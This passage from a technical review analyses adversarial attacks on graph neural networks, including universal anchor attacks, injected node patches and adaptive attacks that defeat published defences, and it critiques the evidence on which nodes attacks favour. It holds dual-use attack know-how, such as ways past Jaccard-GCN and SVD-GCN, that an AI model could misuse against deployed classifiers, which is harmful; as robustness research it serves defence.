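which is negative when $k > d+1$. The anchors outvote the target and its neighbours. A target with four neighbours has five votes on its side, so the attacker needs six anchors. If the anchors' features are twice as typical of their class, each counts double and three are enough. This is probably why the baseline of high-confidence nodes works so well.

Node degrees in Cora are roughly consistent with the idea that the anchors work by outnumbering the target and its neighbors. GUA used an average of 7.9 anchors, well above Cora's mean degree of 3.9. The nodes that GUA fooled had a mean degree of 4.29, compared with 7.08 for those it didn't. Counting the target itself raises these figures to 5.29 and 8.08, and the average number of anchors lies between them.

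This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unfooled nodes include those in the anchors' class, which the attack cannot fool whatever their degree. Both mean degrees are also above 3.9, so they must either cover only some of the nodes or count each node's link to itself.

Per-target attacks provide better evidence. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) attacked nodes with degrees from 1 to 25 and found that the budget needed to change a node's label is usually proportional to its degree, as expected if its neighbors vote on the label.

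On Pol.Blogs the mean degree is about 27, so an average blog has 28 votes for its own class, and 26.6 anchors would narrowly fail to outvote them. But 45 anchors would easily outvote them, and using that many raised the success rate by only five points. Having few classes therefore seems to matter more on Pol.Blogs than having many links.

A real GCN doesn't weigh all votes equally. With its weights of $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_t \tilde{d}_j}$ for neighbour $j$ of target $t$, the anchors win after one round of mixing if

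$$\sum_{\text{anchors } a} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_a}} \;>\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_t}} + \sum_{\text{neighbours } j} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_j}} .$$

An anchor with few links influences the target more than one with many. The second layer complicates this, because an anchor also passes on features from its own neighbours and sends some of the target's own features back to it.

The table gives the smallest number of anchors that changes the label of a target with four neighbours. The calculation assumes that every node around the target supports the target's original class, that the anchors' other neighbours support the anchors' class, and that all of these nodes have four links. It leaves out the learned weights and ReLU.

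| Mixing | Anchors with 1 other link | Anchors with 98 other links |
|---|---|---|
| One round, plain average | 6 | 6 |
| One round, GCN weights | 4 | 20 |
| Two rounds, plain average | 11 | 5 |
| Two rounds, GCN weights | 7 | 5 |

In the last row, a well-connected anchor's many neighbours offset its weak individual influence. All four values for two rounds are between 5 and 11, so the rule $k > d+1$ is a reasonable guide to the number of anchors, but it is little help in choosing the best ones.

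Nearly all of GUA's success comes from giving the target enough new neighbours of one class, so it is due more to labels than to structure. On Cora, the search for particular nodes adds 4.6 percentage points to the simple baseline. Only this gain could reflect special positions, and it could also reflect a better choice of features. The baseline does involve some structure, since a GCN tends to be most confident about nodes whose neighbours share their class, but that property also depends on labels.

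### Strengthening the anchors with fake nodes

An attacker can use fewer links if each one has more influence on the target's predicted class. The targeted universal attack (TUA), introduced by Dai and colleagues in 2020, takes this approach. It links the target to a few existing nodes of the attacker's chosen class, called attack nodes, and attaches two fake nodes to each of them.

The fake nodes start with no features at all. To fill them in, the attacker takes 20 nodes from other classes and links each of them in turn to the attack nodes. For every possible feature of every fake node, the attacker computes the gradient of

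$$\sum_{v} \Big( Z_{v,\,c_A} - Z_{v,\,c_v} \Big),$$

where $Z_{v,c_A}$ is the probability that the GCN gives the attacker's class for node $v$, and $Z_{v,c_v}$ is the probability of its current class. The attack switches on the feature with the largest gradient and repeats this 25 times, so six fake nodes share 25 features. From then on, the attacker only has to link a new target to the attack nodes.

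The table gives success rates averaged over the classes, including results for PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes in three classes.

| Graph | One attack node | Three attack nodes | Lowest and highest class, three attack nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 48.8% | 84.3% | 54.6% to 95.1% |
| Citeseer | 47.7% | 77.0% | 57.7% to 99.6% |
| PubMed | 73.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% to 97.6% |

The average over all 16 classes is 83% with three attack nodes and six fake ones. By the voting rule, the four neighbours of an average Cora node should outvote three ordinary nodes, so the fake features probably account for much of the attack's success. But Dai and colleagues did not run the obvious control of linking targets to the same three nodes without fake neighbours.

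These rates look almost identical to GUA's on Cora and Citeseer, but the tests differ. TUA has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. But Dai and colleagues left nodes of the attacker's class out of the test, whereas these nodes count as failures for GUA. If all seven of Cora's classes were the same size, counting them as failures would lower TUA's 84.3% to about 72%.

TUA provides even less evidence than GUA that attack nodes need special positions in the graph, because Dai and colleagues chose TUA's attack nodes at random within each class. Success depended heavily on the class. On Citeseer, a single attack node from one class succeeded on 98.3% of targets, while one from another class succeeded on 17.1%. Changing the 20 nodes used to compute the features mattered much less, and the standard deviation of the success rate was at most 3.8 points for any class.

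In one respect, TUA is better evidence than GUA of a flaw in the network. It adds only three links to the target, compared with GUA's eight, so it is less likely to change the target's most probable true class. More of TUA's successes may therefore be real errors, caused by the GCN relying on features two links away.

### GUAP and the links of injected nodes

GUA and TUA rely on existing nodes that the attacker controls. GUAP, which Zang and colleagues published in 2023, instead injects a patch of new nodes and computes their links to the rest of the graph.

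The algorithm draws the new nodes' features at random, using the average and spread of each feature in the original graph. It then trains the links by alternating between two steps for each training node:

- A DeepFool-like step changes the target's links to the patch until the target crosses the nearest decision boundary.
- A gradient step changes the patch's other links to reduce the network's loss on the remaining training nodes.

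As in GUA, the algorithm projects and clips the values and rounds them after each pass. Leaving out the clipping lowered the success rate on Cora from 91.4% to 82.2%.

Zang and colleagues compared GUAP with GUA and with several altered versions of GUAP. The patch had 29 nodes on Cora, 33 on Citeseer and 45 on Pol.Blogs, and GUA had the same number of anchors. FGA, a gradient-based attack, could flip as many patch links as GUAP but chose them separately for each target. Values are success rates in percent.

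| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pol.Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUA | 86.5 | 82.2 | 48.4 |
| GUAP | 91.4 | 85.0 | 51.1 |
| GUAP with new random features after training | 91.4 | 85.0 | 51.1 |
| GUAP with about as many links, placed at random | 58.3 | 62.7 | 20.0 |
| GUAP with no links until the attack | 28.3 | 25.0 | 14.6 |
| FGA, per target | 94.9 | 92.9 | 42.7 |

Replacing the features makes no difference, while placing the links at random lowers the success rate by between 22 and 33 points. The patch's effect therefore depends on which existing nodes it is linked to. This is not necessarily evidence for a structural pattern, because links to nodes of a single class would have the same effect, since the patch nodes would pass that class's features on to the target. A test of structure would have to compare the trained links with random links to nodes of the same classes. GUAP's success rate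 of about one half on Pol.Blogs again suggests that the attack pushes targets towards one of two classes.

The patch barely affected other nodes, changing overall accuracy by less than 0.4 points on all three graphs. By contrast, when each possible patch link existed with probability one half, 68.8% of attacks on Cora succeeded, but accuracy on the whole graph fell by 46 points, a drop that would be noticed immediately.

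The trained patch may also be conspicuous because its nodes can have so many links. The projection limits each new node's list of links to a norm of 10, but every value above 0.5 becomes a link, so a new node can end up with nearly 400, compared with about four for the average Cora node. Zang and colleagues chose this limit to maximize the success rate, regardless of how dense the patch became. They say an attacker could lower the limit to make the patch look more natural, though the attack would succeed less often.

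GUAP transfers well to GAT on the two citation networks, with success rates of 90.9% on Cora and 85.0% on Citeseer. It transfers poorly to FastGCN and AS-GCN, which use a sample of the nodes in each layer, with success rates between 31% and 42% on the three graphs. A patch that makes up 1% of the nodes often isn't in the sample. On DeepWalk, the patch had a success rate of 81.0% on Cora, but it also lowered accuracy on the whole graph by 41 points, which is closer to general disruption than to a successful attack on chosen targets.

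### Several sets of anchors

A single set of anchors can't fool nodes of its own class. *Multifaceted Anchor Nodes Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, 2024) introduces MFAN, which trains several sets together with a second network that picks one of them for each target. MFAN is a direct successor to GUA and GUAP, and Zhu reports that it performed better than earlier attacks on five real graphs.

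The class ceiling explains the weakness of using only one set of anchors better than distance does. Zhu argues that one set is too weak because many targets are far from the anchors, but this is doubtful, since flipping a missing link makes an anchor a direct neighbour of the target however far away it was. With one set from each of two classes, the attacker can use each set against members of the other class. On Pol.Blogs this would raise the ceiling from about 50% to 100%.

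MFAN is slightly less universal than GUA because it chooses one of four sets for each target. That choice takes two bits of information, compared with about 11 bits for choosing any one node in Cora.

Zhu also argues for anchors on practical grounds. An attacker in a social network has to buy or hijack an account before changing its links, and most per-target attacks need different accounts for each target. MFAN therefore sets one budget for the number of controlled nodes used against a single target and another for the number used against all targets together.

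Attacks that reuse the same nodes need more flips than attacks that choose a node for each target. In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) allowed the attacker to add or remove just one link. Accuracy on Cora fell from 80.5% to 70.5% when a random node made the change, and to 29.7% when the attacker used gradients to choose the node separately for each target. One flip chosen this way makes at least 63% of the correct predictions wrong, while GUA needs about eight flips to change 84% of the labels. Universal perturbations for images are likewise much larger than per-image ones.

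### Nodes that per-target attacks keep choosing

Even attacks that can choose different nodes for each target often choose the same ones. In *GUARD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran three gradient-based attacks on many targets, with a budget equal to each target's degree, and counted how often each node was chosen as a new neighbour. The 50 most popular nodes, which make up 2% of the nodes in their version of Cora and 0.25% in PubMed, accounted for nearly 90% of the choices on Cora and 80% on PubMed.

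They explain this with a GCN that has a single layer. Let $s_{v,c}$ be the score that node $v$'s features give to class $c$, $Z_{u,c}$ the probability the network gives to class $c$ for target $u$, and $y_u$ the target's label. When the attacker compares possible new neighbours $v$ for the same target, the gradient ranks them by

$$\frac{\sum_c Z_{u,c}\, s_{v,c} - s_{v,y_u}}{\sqrt{d_v}} ,$$

where $d_v$ is the number of links of $v$. The best new neighbour has features that speak against the target's label, and few links to dilute them. The target enters the formula only through its label and predicted probabilities. Attacks on two targets with the same label and similar predictions will therefore choose the same node, wherever the targets are in the graph.

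The popular nodes could therefore be several short lists, one for each target class, rather than one universal set. Cora has seven classes, so seven popular nodes per class would make 49 nodes. Counting the choices separately for each target class would show which is the case.

Random choice would produce part of the apparent preference for nodes with few links, especially on PubMed. Li and colleagues report that most of the 500 most popular nodes have at most two links, but so do 36% of all nodes on Cora and 63% on PubMed. They say that the formula also holds for more layers. But in the worked example above, well-connected anchors did slightly better than sparsely connected ones after a second round of mixing, so a one-layer derivation can't fully explain the preference.

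Li and colleagues turned the finding into a defence, which is also called GUARD. It gives each node a score based on the formula, averaged over a sample of labelled nodes:

$$I(v) = \frac{1}{d_v^{\alpha}}\left(\max_c s_{v,c} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{u=1}^{m} s_{v,y_u}\right).$$

GUARD puts the $k$ nodes with the highest scores on a blacklist, which is the same for every target. Before the network classifies a target, GUARD deletes any links between the target and these nodes. It is therefore a universal defence in much the same sense as GUA is a universal attack. Li and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$, although the derivation gives $\alpha = 0.5$. This divides the score of a node with four links by 16 instead of 2, so the scoring favours low-degree nodes much more than the theory justifies.

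The table gives a GCN's accuracy in percent on 1,000 targets, with 200 blacklisted nodes on Cora and 500 on PubMed. SGA is one of the three gradient-based attacks.

| Blacklist | Cora, SGA | Cora, Nettack | PubMed, SGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Random nodes | 15.3 | 10.9 | 4.3 |
| Nodes with the fewest links | 38.7 | 22.6 | 4.0 |
| GUARD | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.6 |

Without an attack, the GCN's accuracy was 82.7% on Cora and 84.2% on PubMed, and GUARD left both practically unchanged. Deleting links to blacklisted nodes does little harm because few ordinary nodes have any. Comparison with the third row shows that low degree alone identifies some of the nodes the attacks use on Cora but almost none on PubMed, so the features must matter a great deal.

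### Defences tested against the wrong attacks

An important limitation of GUARD's results, as with most defences for GNNs, is that they do not cover adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. Li and colleagues computed every attack on an ordinary GCN or a similar model and then applied the edited graph to the defended network. The attacker did not know about the blacklist.

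Mujkanovic and colleagues examined 49 published defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. They chose seven of the most popular, covering different approaches, and designed an adaptive attack for each. These attacks reduced robustness, measured over a range of budgets, by 40% on average compared with non-adaptive attacks. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN with well-tuned settings.

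Some of these attacks were easy to build. The defence Jaccard-GCN removes links between nodes with dissimilar features, so the attacker only has to add links between nodes similar enough to pass the filter. A first working attack took about half an hour. An attack on SVD-GCN took three days. This defence replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns, so Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated which new links would survive the simplification and restricted the attack to those. Changing at most 2% of the links in Cora-ML reduced accuracy to below 24%.

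The successful edits differed between defences. Against SVD-GCN, linking targets to nodes with many links was especially effective, the opposite of what Li and colleagues saw on ordinary GCNs. Against three other defences, deleting links was unusually effective. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that a single perturbation that defeats every defence is unlikely to exist. Perturbations sometimes transferred from one defended model to another, but in 15 of 16 cases the attack designed for a model was the strongest against it.

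Li and colleagues cite this study when they discuss the weakness of rival defences, but they did not put GUARD through the same kind of test or test it against GUA or GUAP. An attacker who knows the blacklist can choose other nodes. Li and colleagues' scores on Cora are very small beyond the 200th node, which suggests that the remaining nodes would make weaker neighbours. But GUA's baseline suggests the opposite, because on Cora any group of high-confidence nodes from one class may do nearly as well as the best anchors. GUAP's patch could also escape a list drawn up before the new nodes were added. Recomputing the list might not help, because dividing by the square of the degree would give densely linked patch nodes very low scores. A simple first test would be to run Nettack again with the 200 blacklisted nodes excluded.

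## Which edges attacks on individual nodes choose

Nettack and similar attacks compute a new edit for every target, so the edits for two targets need not be alike. If the edits still share a structure, an attacker could perhaps fix that structure in advance and skip the computation. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, a follow-up to the Nettack paper, Zügner, Borchert and colleagues (2020) reported that adversarial perturbations do follow patterns. They called this finding a first step towards detecting attacks.

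Stephan Günnemann, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the later study of defences by Mujkanovic and colleagues. That study examines five properties of the edits: the nodes' degrees, their closeness to the rest of the graph, whether their labels match, how similar their features are, and the share of deletions. Against every model, the attacks mostly added links. When they aimed to damage the whole graph, they tended to choose nodes with fewer links than average. Other studies report both patterns too, but how much they mean depends on what the chosen edges are compared with.

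### Links to dissimilar nodes

The most widely reported pattern is that attacks link targets to nodes with different features and labels. *DeepInsight* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2021) credits this finding to a 2019 paper by Wu, Wang and others, who checked it by measuring the similarity of linked nodes' features. The Jaccard-GCN defence relies on the same pattern and removes links between dissimilar nodes. *Structack* (2021), a paper on attacks that use only the graph's structure, mentions further analyses with the same result.

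Averaging over neighbours explains it. Suppose the network takes the plain average $m$ of $n$ values, those of the target and its neighbours. Adding a neighbour with value $s$ changes the average by

$$\frac{s-m}{n+1},$$

and deleting a neighbour with value $s$ changes it by

$$\frac{m-s}{n-1}.$$

In both cases, the effect grows with the difference between $s$ and the average. If a target and its four neighbours all have the value 1, adding a neighbour with the value −1 lowers the average from 1 to 0.67, but deleting a neighbour leaves it at 1. On a homophilous graph, a target's existing neighbours mostly resemble it, so deleting them has little effect and the attacker has to add a neighbour that differs from them.

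The tendency of attacks to add links between dissimilar nodes is less informative than it sounds, because random edits would show much of it too. A Cora node with four links has 2,703 possible new neighbours and only four links to delete, so 99.9% of the possible changes to its own links are additions. If Cora's seven classes were the same size, about 86% of the possible new neighbours would have a different label from the target. An attack that chose among these changes at random would therefore mostly add links between classes. A preference for dissimilar nodes should be measured against all the changes the attack was allowed to make. Comparing the attack's edits with the graph's existing links exaggerates the preference, because most of those links join similar nodes.

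Dissimilarity also doesn't explain most of an attack's success. In the 2018 Nettack experiments on Cora, random links to nodes of other classes did far less damage than the links Nettack chose. The nodes Nettack picks must therefore differ from other nodes with the wrong label. They differ partly in how strongly their features point to another class, but their position in the graph could also matter.

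### Evidence for central nodes

*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) used ten measures of graph structure to compare the edges an attack changed with those it left alone. The attacks were Nettack with four flips per target, Mettack with a budget of 10%, and one that makes random changes. Mettack is a poisoning attack designed to lower accuracy on the whole graph. It estimates how each possible flip would affect the network after training, makes the flip with the largest effect, and repeats.

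Several of the measures describe how central a node is:

- Betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it.
- Closeness is high if the node is only a few links away from most others.
- Eigenvector centrality is high if the node's neighbours are themselves central.

A node's clustering coefficient is the fraction of its neighbour pairs that are linked. The table shows the average for changed edges divided by the average for unchanged ones, so 1 means no difference.

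| Measure | Mettack | Nettack | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Betweenness | 4.9 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Closeness | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 4.5 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Edge betweenness | 2.8 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that attacks tend to exploit central positions and that measures of centrality could help detect them. But random changes, which can't exploit anything, show the same pattern in a weaker form. The researchers do not say which graph these figures come from, and they report no significance test.

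The edits probably produce much of the difference. An added link has no edge betweenness before the attack, so at least that measure must be computed on the graph after the attack. When a new link connects distant parts of a sparse graph, many shortest paths will run through it and the nodes at its ends. The attack therefore makes these nodes central, even if they were ordinary before.

The figures for degree support this explanation. Under random changes, the average degree is 4.51 for changed edges and 3.35 for unchanged ones, a gap of 1.16. If an attacker adds 10% more edges at random to a graph this sparse, the nodes that receive new edges gain about 1.2 each on average, which would account for the whole gap.

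The same calculation works for Nettack. Adding four links raises the target's degree by four and each new neighbour's by one. The average increase is 1.6 if we count each of the five nodes once, and 2.5 if we count both ends of each new link. The measured gap is 1.51, below both averages. If Wu and colleagues measured degree after the attack, the nodes Nettack chose had no more links than usual before it, and possibly fewer.

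The evidence for betweenness is stronger, since Nettack's ratio is 6.1, well above the 2.5 for random changes. But this gap may arise because Nettack adds four links to one target, which puts that target on more shortest paths, while the random attack spreads its links over the graph. A fairer control would add four random links to each of the same targets.

### Evidence for nodes with few links

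Sharma and colleagues designed TANDIS, an attack that needs no knowledge of the model or its task. For each target in Cora, they ranked every node to which the attack could add or remove a link, first by a structural property and separately by how much flipping the link would distort the target's neighbourhood. They measured how well the two rankings agree with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

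| Property of the node | Correlation with distortion |
|---|---|
| Clustering coefficient | +0.25 ± 0.004 |
| Feature similarity to the target | −0.20 ± 0.196 |
| Degree | −0.15 ± 0.008 |
| Five other properties, such as conductance | 0.01 to 0.03, not significant |

Adding links to nodes with few links and tightly connected neighbours thus caused somewhat more distortion. This comparison avoids the problem with existing links because it covers every candidate. But the correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.25 means one ranking accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. With about 2,700 nodes, even a correlation of 0.06 would be significant at the 0.001 level that Sharma and colleagues report.

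The outcome is also distortion rather than misclassification. TANDIS measures distortion on node embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate network computes to summarise each node's surroundings. Distortion is large if the target's embedding ends up far from its old neighbourhood and close to its new one. On Cora, one flip chosen this way lowered accuracy by 19.2% of its original value for a GCN, but by only 2.6% for GraphSAGE, another GNN. A node that causes a lot of distortion may therefore do little harm to a particular classifier.

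Sharma and colleagues found the result for degree surprising because, by their first definition of distortion, well-connected nodes should do the most damage. They define distortion as the share of nodes that the old and new neighbourhoods do not have in common. Suppose a target has 30 nodes within two links. A new link to a node with two other neighbours adds three nodes, so the distortion is $1 - 30/33 = 9\%$. A new link to a node with 60 other neighbours adds 61, so the distortion is $1 - 30/91 = 67\%$. The preference for nodes with few links apparently arises only when the embeddings are used, so the way a study defines damage can reverse the pattern.

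They suggest that nodes with high clustering are effective because they give the target a short route to many others. This is doubtful, because links between a node's neighbours do not increase the number of nodes the target can reach through it in two steps. They also point out that degree and clustering are negatively correlated, so the two findings may reflect the same effect.

### What Nettack's formula favours

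Zhu and colleagues, the authors of *DeepInsight*, tried to derive the preference for low degree from Nettack's own objective. In the GCN without ReLU that Nettack uses, node $j$'s features enter the target $t$'s score with weight

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{tj} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_t\,\tilde{d}_j}} \sum_{k} \frac{1}{\tilde{d}_k},$$

where the sum covers every node $k$ linked to both $t$ and $j$, and each node counts as linked to itself. Zhu and colleagues read two preferences off this formula. The weight is larger if $j$ has few links, and it grows with the number of neighbours $j$ shares with the target.

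But as with GUA's anchors, a new neighbour also passes on the features of its own neighbours. The table compares two possible new neighbours for a target whose link count $\tilde{d}_t$ is 5 after the edit, assuming that the new neighbour's other neighbours also have link counts of 5.

| Weight in the target's score | New neighbour with 1 other link | New neighbour with 98 other links |
|---|---|---|
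| Its own features | 0.138 | 0.009 |
| Features of its other neighbours | 0.067 | 0.196 |

The totals are almost the same, at about 0.20, but the poorly connected node's influence comes from its own features, while the hub's comes through its 98 neighbours. If those neighbours all belong to the hub's class, the hub is about as useful to the attacker as the poorly connected node. If their classes are mixed, their influence largely cancels out and only 0.009 remains. Under the formula, low degree is better only when a hub's neighbours are less typical of the wrong class than a good single node is, so the best position again depends on labels and features.

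### Different attacks leave different traces

Zhu and colleagues then looked for these preferences in Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and Pol.Blogs. For each successfully attacked target, they computed 17 properties of the node and its two-hop surroundings, before and after the attack. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to tell the two versions apart, and ranked the properties by how much each one helped.

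Nettack mainly changed the target's degree and betweenness and the average closeness of the surrounding nodes. On Pol.Blogs, which has few low-degree nodes, clustering was the most useful clue because the targets gained neighbours that were already linked to each other. Mettack had similar but stronger effects. GradArgmax, a gradient attack that could delete up to two links, mostly changed the share of surrounding nodes that had only one neighbour.

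Using four properties, the forest identified Nettack's changes with 81% to 91% accuracy, depending on the graph. Its accuracy was 91% to 97% for Mettack and 96% to 98% for GradArgmax. Other classifiers could also identify which of the three attacks had edited a graph. The edits are therefore easy to detect, even though Nettack has a test meant to keep its own unnoticeable.

These results do not show that each attack tends to select a particular kind of position. GradArgmax's trace comes partly from the rule that it could only delete edges. On the three citation graphs, most of its successful attacks left the target with no neighbours, which is easy to recognise. Nettack's targets gained degree because Nettack mostly adds edges, and adding edges at random would also have raised their degree.

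The average degree of the target's neighbours fell under Nettack, but random additions would tend to lower it too, so the fall alone does not show that Nettack favours nodes with few links. A node's existing neighbours tend to be better connected than the average node, because well-connected nodes are neighbours of many others. In a star of ten nodes, for example, the average degree is only 1.8, but every outer node's sole neighbour is the hub, which has nine links. Linking one outer node to any other lowers the average degree of its neighbours from 9 to 5.5. Zhu and colleagues have no random attack for comparison.

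### Why the studies disagree

One study finds that attacks favour central nodes, but several others find that they favour nodes with few links. The table shows what each study compared.

| Study | Attack | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Mettack, Nettack | Changed and unchanged edges | Higher centrality and degree |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mettack, Nettack | The target's surroundings before and after | More central targets, neighbours with fewer links |
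| Sharma and colleagues | Single flips for TANDIS | All candidate nodes | More distortion from low degree and high clustering |
| Li and colleagues | Three gradient attacks | How often each node is chosen | Mostly nodes with at most two links |
| Mujkanovic and colleagues | Attacks on the whole graph | The graph's average degree | Below-average degree |

Wu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both studied Mettack and Nettack, so a difference between attacks can't be the main reason. A better explanation is that the studies look at different ends of the new links. If an attack connects a target that has four links to six nodes with one link each, the target ends up with ten links and its new neighbours with two. The target has become more central, although the attack chose poorly connected nodes to link it to, and averaging over both ends of the new links hides this difference.

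Accounts differ even for Mettack alone. Zügner and Günnemann, who introduced it in 2019, compared its added links with the original ones by path length, edge betweenness and degree, and according to Zhu and colleagues found no significant change. *Structack* describes a slight tendency for Mettack to connect nodes of low degree. Wu and colleagues' ratio of 2.8 for edge betweenness fits neither description well, though it may come from a different graph or budget.

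Attacks on the whole graph also select which nodes to target. A few edge flips can outweigh the other links of a low-degree node, so an attack that maximizes errors for a fixed number of flips will target such nodes first. The low average degree of the edited nodes may therefore reflect the targets more than the nodes used to attack them. Studies of single targets avoid this problem because the attack does not select the target.

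Ngo and colleagues, whose benchmark includes more than 446,000 experiments, call some of the earlier evidence on degree and margin anecdotal because it often came from small graphs such as Cora, and from coarse groupings or single cases. Their results on degree concern the degree of the targeted nodes, so they don't establish which new neighbours an attack prefers.

### Do the patterns belong to the optimiser?

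The edges an attack chooses also depend on how it searches. A gradient attack treats each entry of the adjacency matrix as a number between 0 and 1 and estimates the effect of adding or removing a link from the effect of a tiny change in its entry. If that estimate is biased towards certain nodes, the attack will keep choosing them whether or not they are the best targets.

There is reason to expect such a bias in a GCN. The gradient weights a new link between $i$ and $j$ by $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\tilde{d}_j}$, using the current link counts, but adding the link raises both counts by one. For a node with a count of 2, the gradient overstates that node's factor in the weight by $\sqrt{3/2} \approx 1.22$, while for a node with a count of 100 the error is only 0.5%. This makes links to poorly connected nodes look more effective than they are. Nettack avoids this bias because it scores each flip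 exactly.

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, a paper later published at the ICLR conference in 2026, searched for edits without gradients. EvA starts with a population of random candidates, each of which is a list of edge flips within the budget. It then improves the population step by step:

1. It applies each candidate to the graph and measures the network's accuracy.
2. It picks pairs of good candidates and joins part of one list to part of the other.
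3. It replaces a few flips at random, mostly with flips that touch nodes the network still classifies correctly.

The standard version keeps 1,024 candidates and runs for 500 rounds. Because it tests whole lists, it can find flips that work well only together. Akhondzadeh and colleagues show cases on Cora-ML where two flips each lower the loss alone but raise it together, which a gradient cannot detect.

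The table gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML in percent. Without an attack, it was 81.1%. The budget is a share of the links that touch the attacked nodes. PR-BCD is the gradient attack that did well in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark.

| Budget | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| 5% | 66.5 | 53.0 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 42.0 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 35.4 |

Across all the experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. On the much larger OGBN-Arxiv graph, however, it did slightly worse than PR-BCD with a budget of 1%, leaving accuracy at 66.9% compared with 66.3%. Attacking the nodes in smaller groups allowed EvA to lower accuracy to 61.1%. Against single targets, PR-BCD was better with one flip and EvA was better with two or more. With up to ten flips per node, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes in Cora-ML and EvA failed on two.

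These gains show that gradient attacks often miss the best edits, so a pattern in their choices may differ from the pattern in the most damaging edits. An attack's objective can also shape its choices as much as its search method does. On Cora-ML with a budget of 5%, an evolutionary search that maximised cross-entropy, a standard training loss, left accuracy at 72.5%, worse for the attacker than PR-BCD's 66.5%. When the search targeted accuracy directly, accuracy fell to 53.0%. Cross-entropy keeps rising as the attack pushes already misclassified nodes further in the wrong direction, so maximising it wastes flips.

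Akhondzadeh and colleagues also compared the edits made by EvA and PR-BCD, using a budget of 10% and ten runs of each attack. Both attacks made most of their flips on nodes with few links, and both favoured one of the seven classes. EvA spread its flips more evenly over the classes than PR-BCD did, and made more of them on well-connected nodes and on nodes that the network had classified with a large margin. The preference for low-degree nodes was therefore weaker in EvA, which doesn't use gradients, but still present. This suggests that gradients exaggerate the preference but don't create it.

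This is limited evidence about individual targets, because neither attack had to target a given node. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also don't compare their results with random flips, and most nodes in a sparse citation graph have few links anyway. Sharma and colleagues' correlations help a little because they come from scoring every single flip, which rules out bias from a search method. They still show a slight advantage for nodes with few links.

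A pattern could be specific to one kind of network even if no optimiser produced it. Mujkanovic and colleagues' attacks on SVD-GCN favoured well-connected nodes, probably because such nodes dominate the graph structure that this defence keeps. A rule of choosing poorly connected nodes would therefore suit attacks on an ordinary GCN but probably fail against SVD-GCN.

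## Attacks that select nodes by their position in the graph

A pattern in an attack's edits may be a by-product of how the attack searches for them. Structack and GOttack test the pattern more directly by building it into an attack and measuring the damage. Structack chooses nodes entirely by position, while GOttack uses position to shortlist nodes and then computes the best choice for each target.

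### Structack

The attack in *Structack* knows only the adjacency matrix. The attacker has no features, labels or model, and may add $k$ links, set at 5% of the graph's links in the main experiments. The rule has four steps:

1. Rank the nodes by a measure of centrality, such as degree, and take the $2k$ lowest.
2. Split them into the $k$ lowest and the $k$ next lowest.
3. Pair each node in one half with a node in the other so that the total similarity of the pairs is as small as possible. Two nodes count as similar if, for example, they are only a few links apart.
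4. Add a link between the nodes of each pair.

The reason for choosing nodes of low centrality is that a GCN gives extra weight to neighbours with few links. The researchers tested this by sorting nodes into ten groups by degree and adding random links between groups. A GCN retrained on the altered graph lost more accuracy when the added links joined nodes of low degree. Links between distant nodes also did more damage than links between close ones.

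They then tried 24 combinations of centrality and similarity measures, some of them partly random, and compared the seven best with other attacks. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a GCN trained on each altered graph. DICE deletes links within classes and adds links between classes, and PGD is a gradient attack.

| Attack | What the attacker knows besides the links | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Pol.Blogs |
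|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.9 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Random links | Nothing | 72.6 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| Structack, best seven versions | Nothing | 71.3–71.9 | 78.4–79.0 | 80.1–80.5 | 75.3–78.9 |
| DICE | Labels | 70.6 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Mettack | Features, some labels | 69.2 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 77.0 |
| PGD | Features, some labels, the model's weights | 63.8 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 83.3 |

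How Structack compares with the informed attacks varies widely by dataset. It matches them on Cora-ML, and its best version beats them all on Pol.Blogs. On Citeseer it has almost no effect, while PGD lowers accuracy by eight points. On Cora, Structack's best version lowers the GCN's accuracy by 5.0 points, compared with 8.3 for PGD and 2.9 for random links, so adding links at random does more than half as much damage there as Structack.

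Centrality mattered more than similarity. Choosing nodes by degree or PageRank, a measure based on random walks, and then pairing them at random worked better than about half of the other combinations. But Structack puts a poorly connected node at both ends of every new link, so its success does not show whether such nodes are useful for attacking other nodes or just easy to attack.

Some versions of Structack take a few seconds on Cora, compared with nearly eight minutes for Mettack, but Structack's changes to the graph are easy to detect. The researchers used a standard test to check whether each attack changed the distributions of node degrees and clustering coefficients. On Cora, most versions of Structack went undetected only if they increased the number of links by no more than 0.75%, well below the 5% used in the table. PGD went undetected at up to 7.5%.

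### Five-node graphlets and orbit counts

GOttack describes positions in much finer detail. Graphlets with two to five nodes come in 30 shapes, 21 of which have five nodes, and these shapes contain 73 orbits in total. Four of the orbits matter most here:

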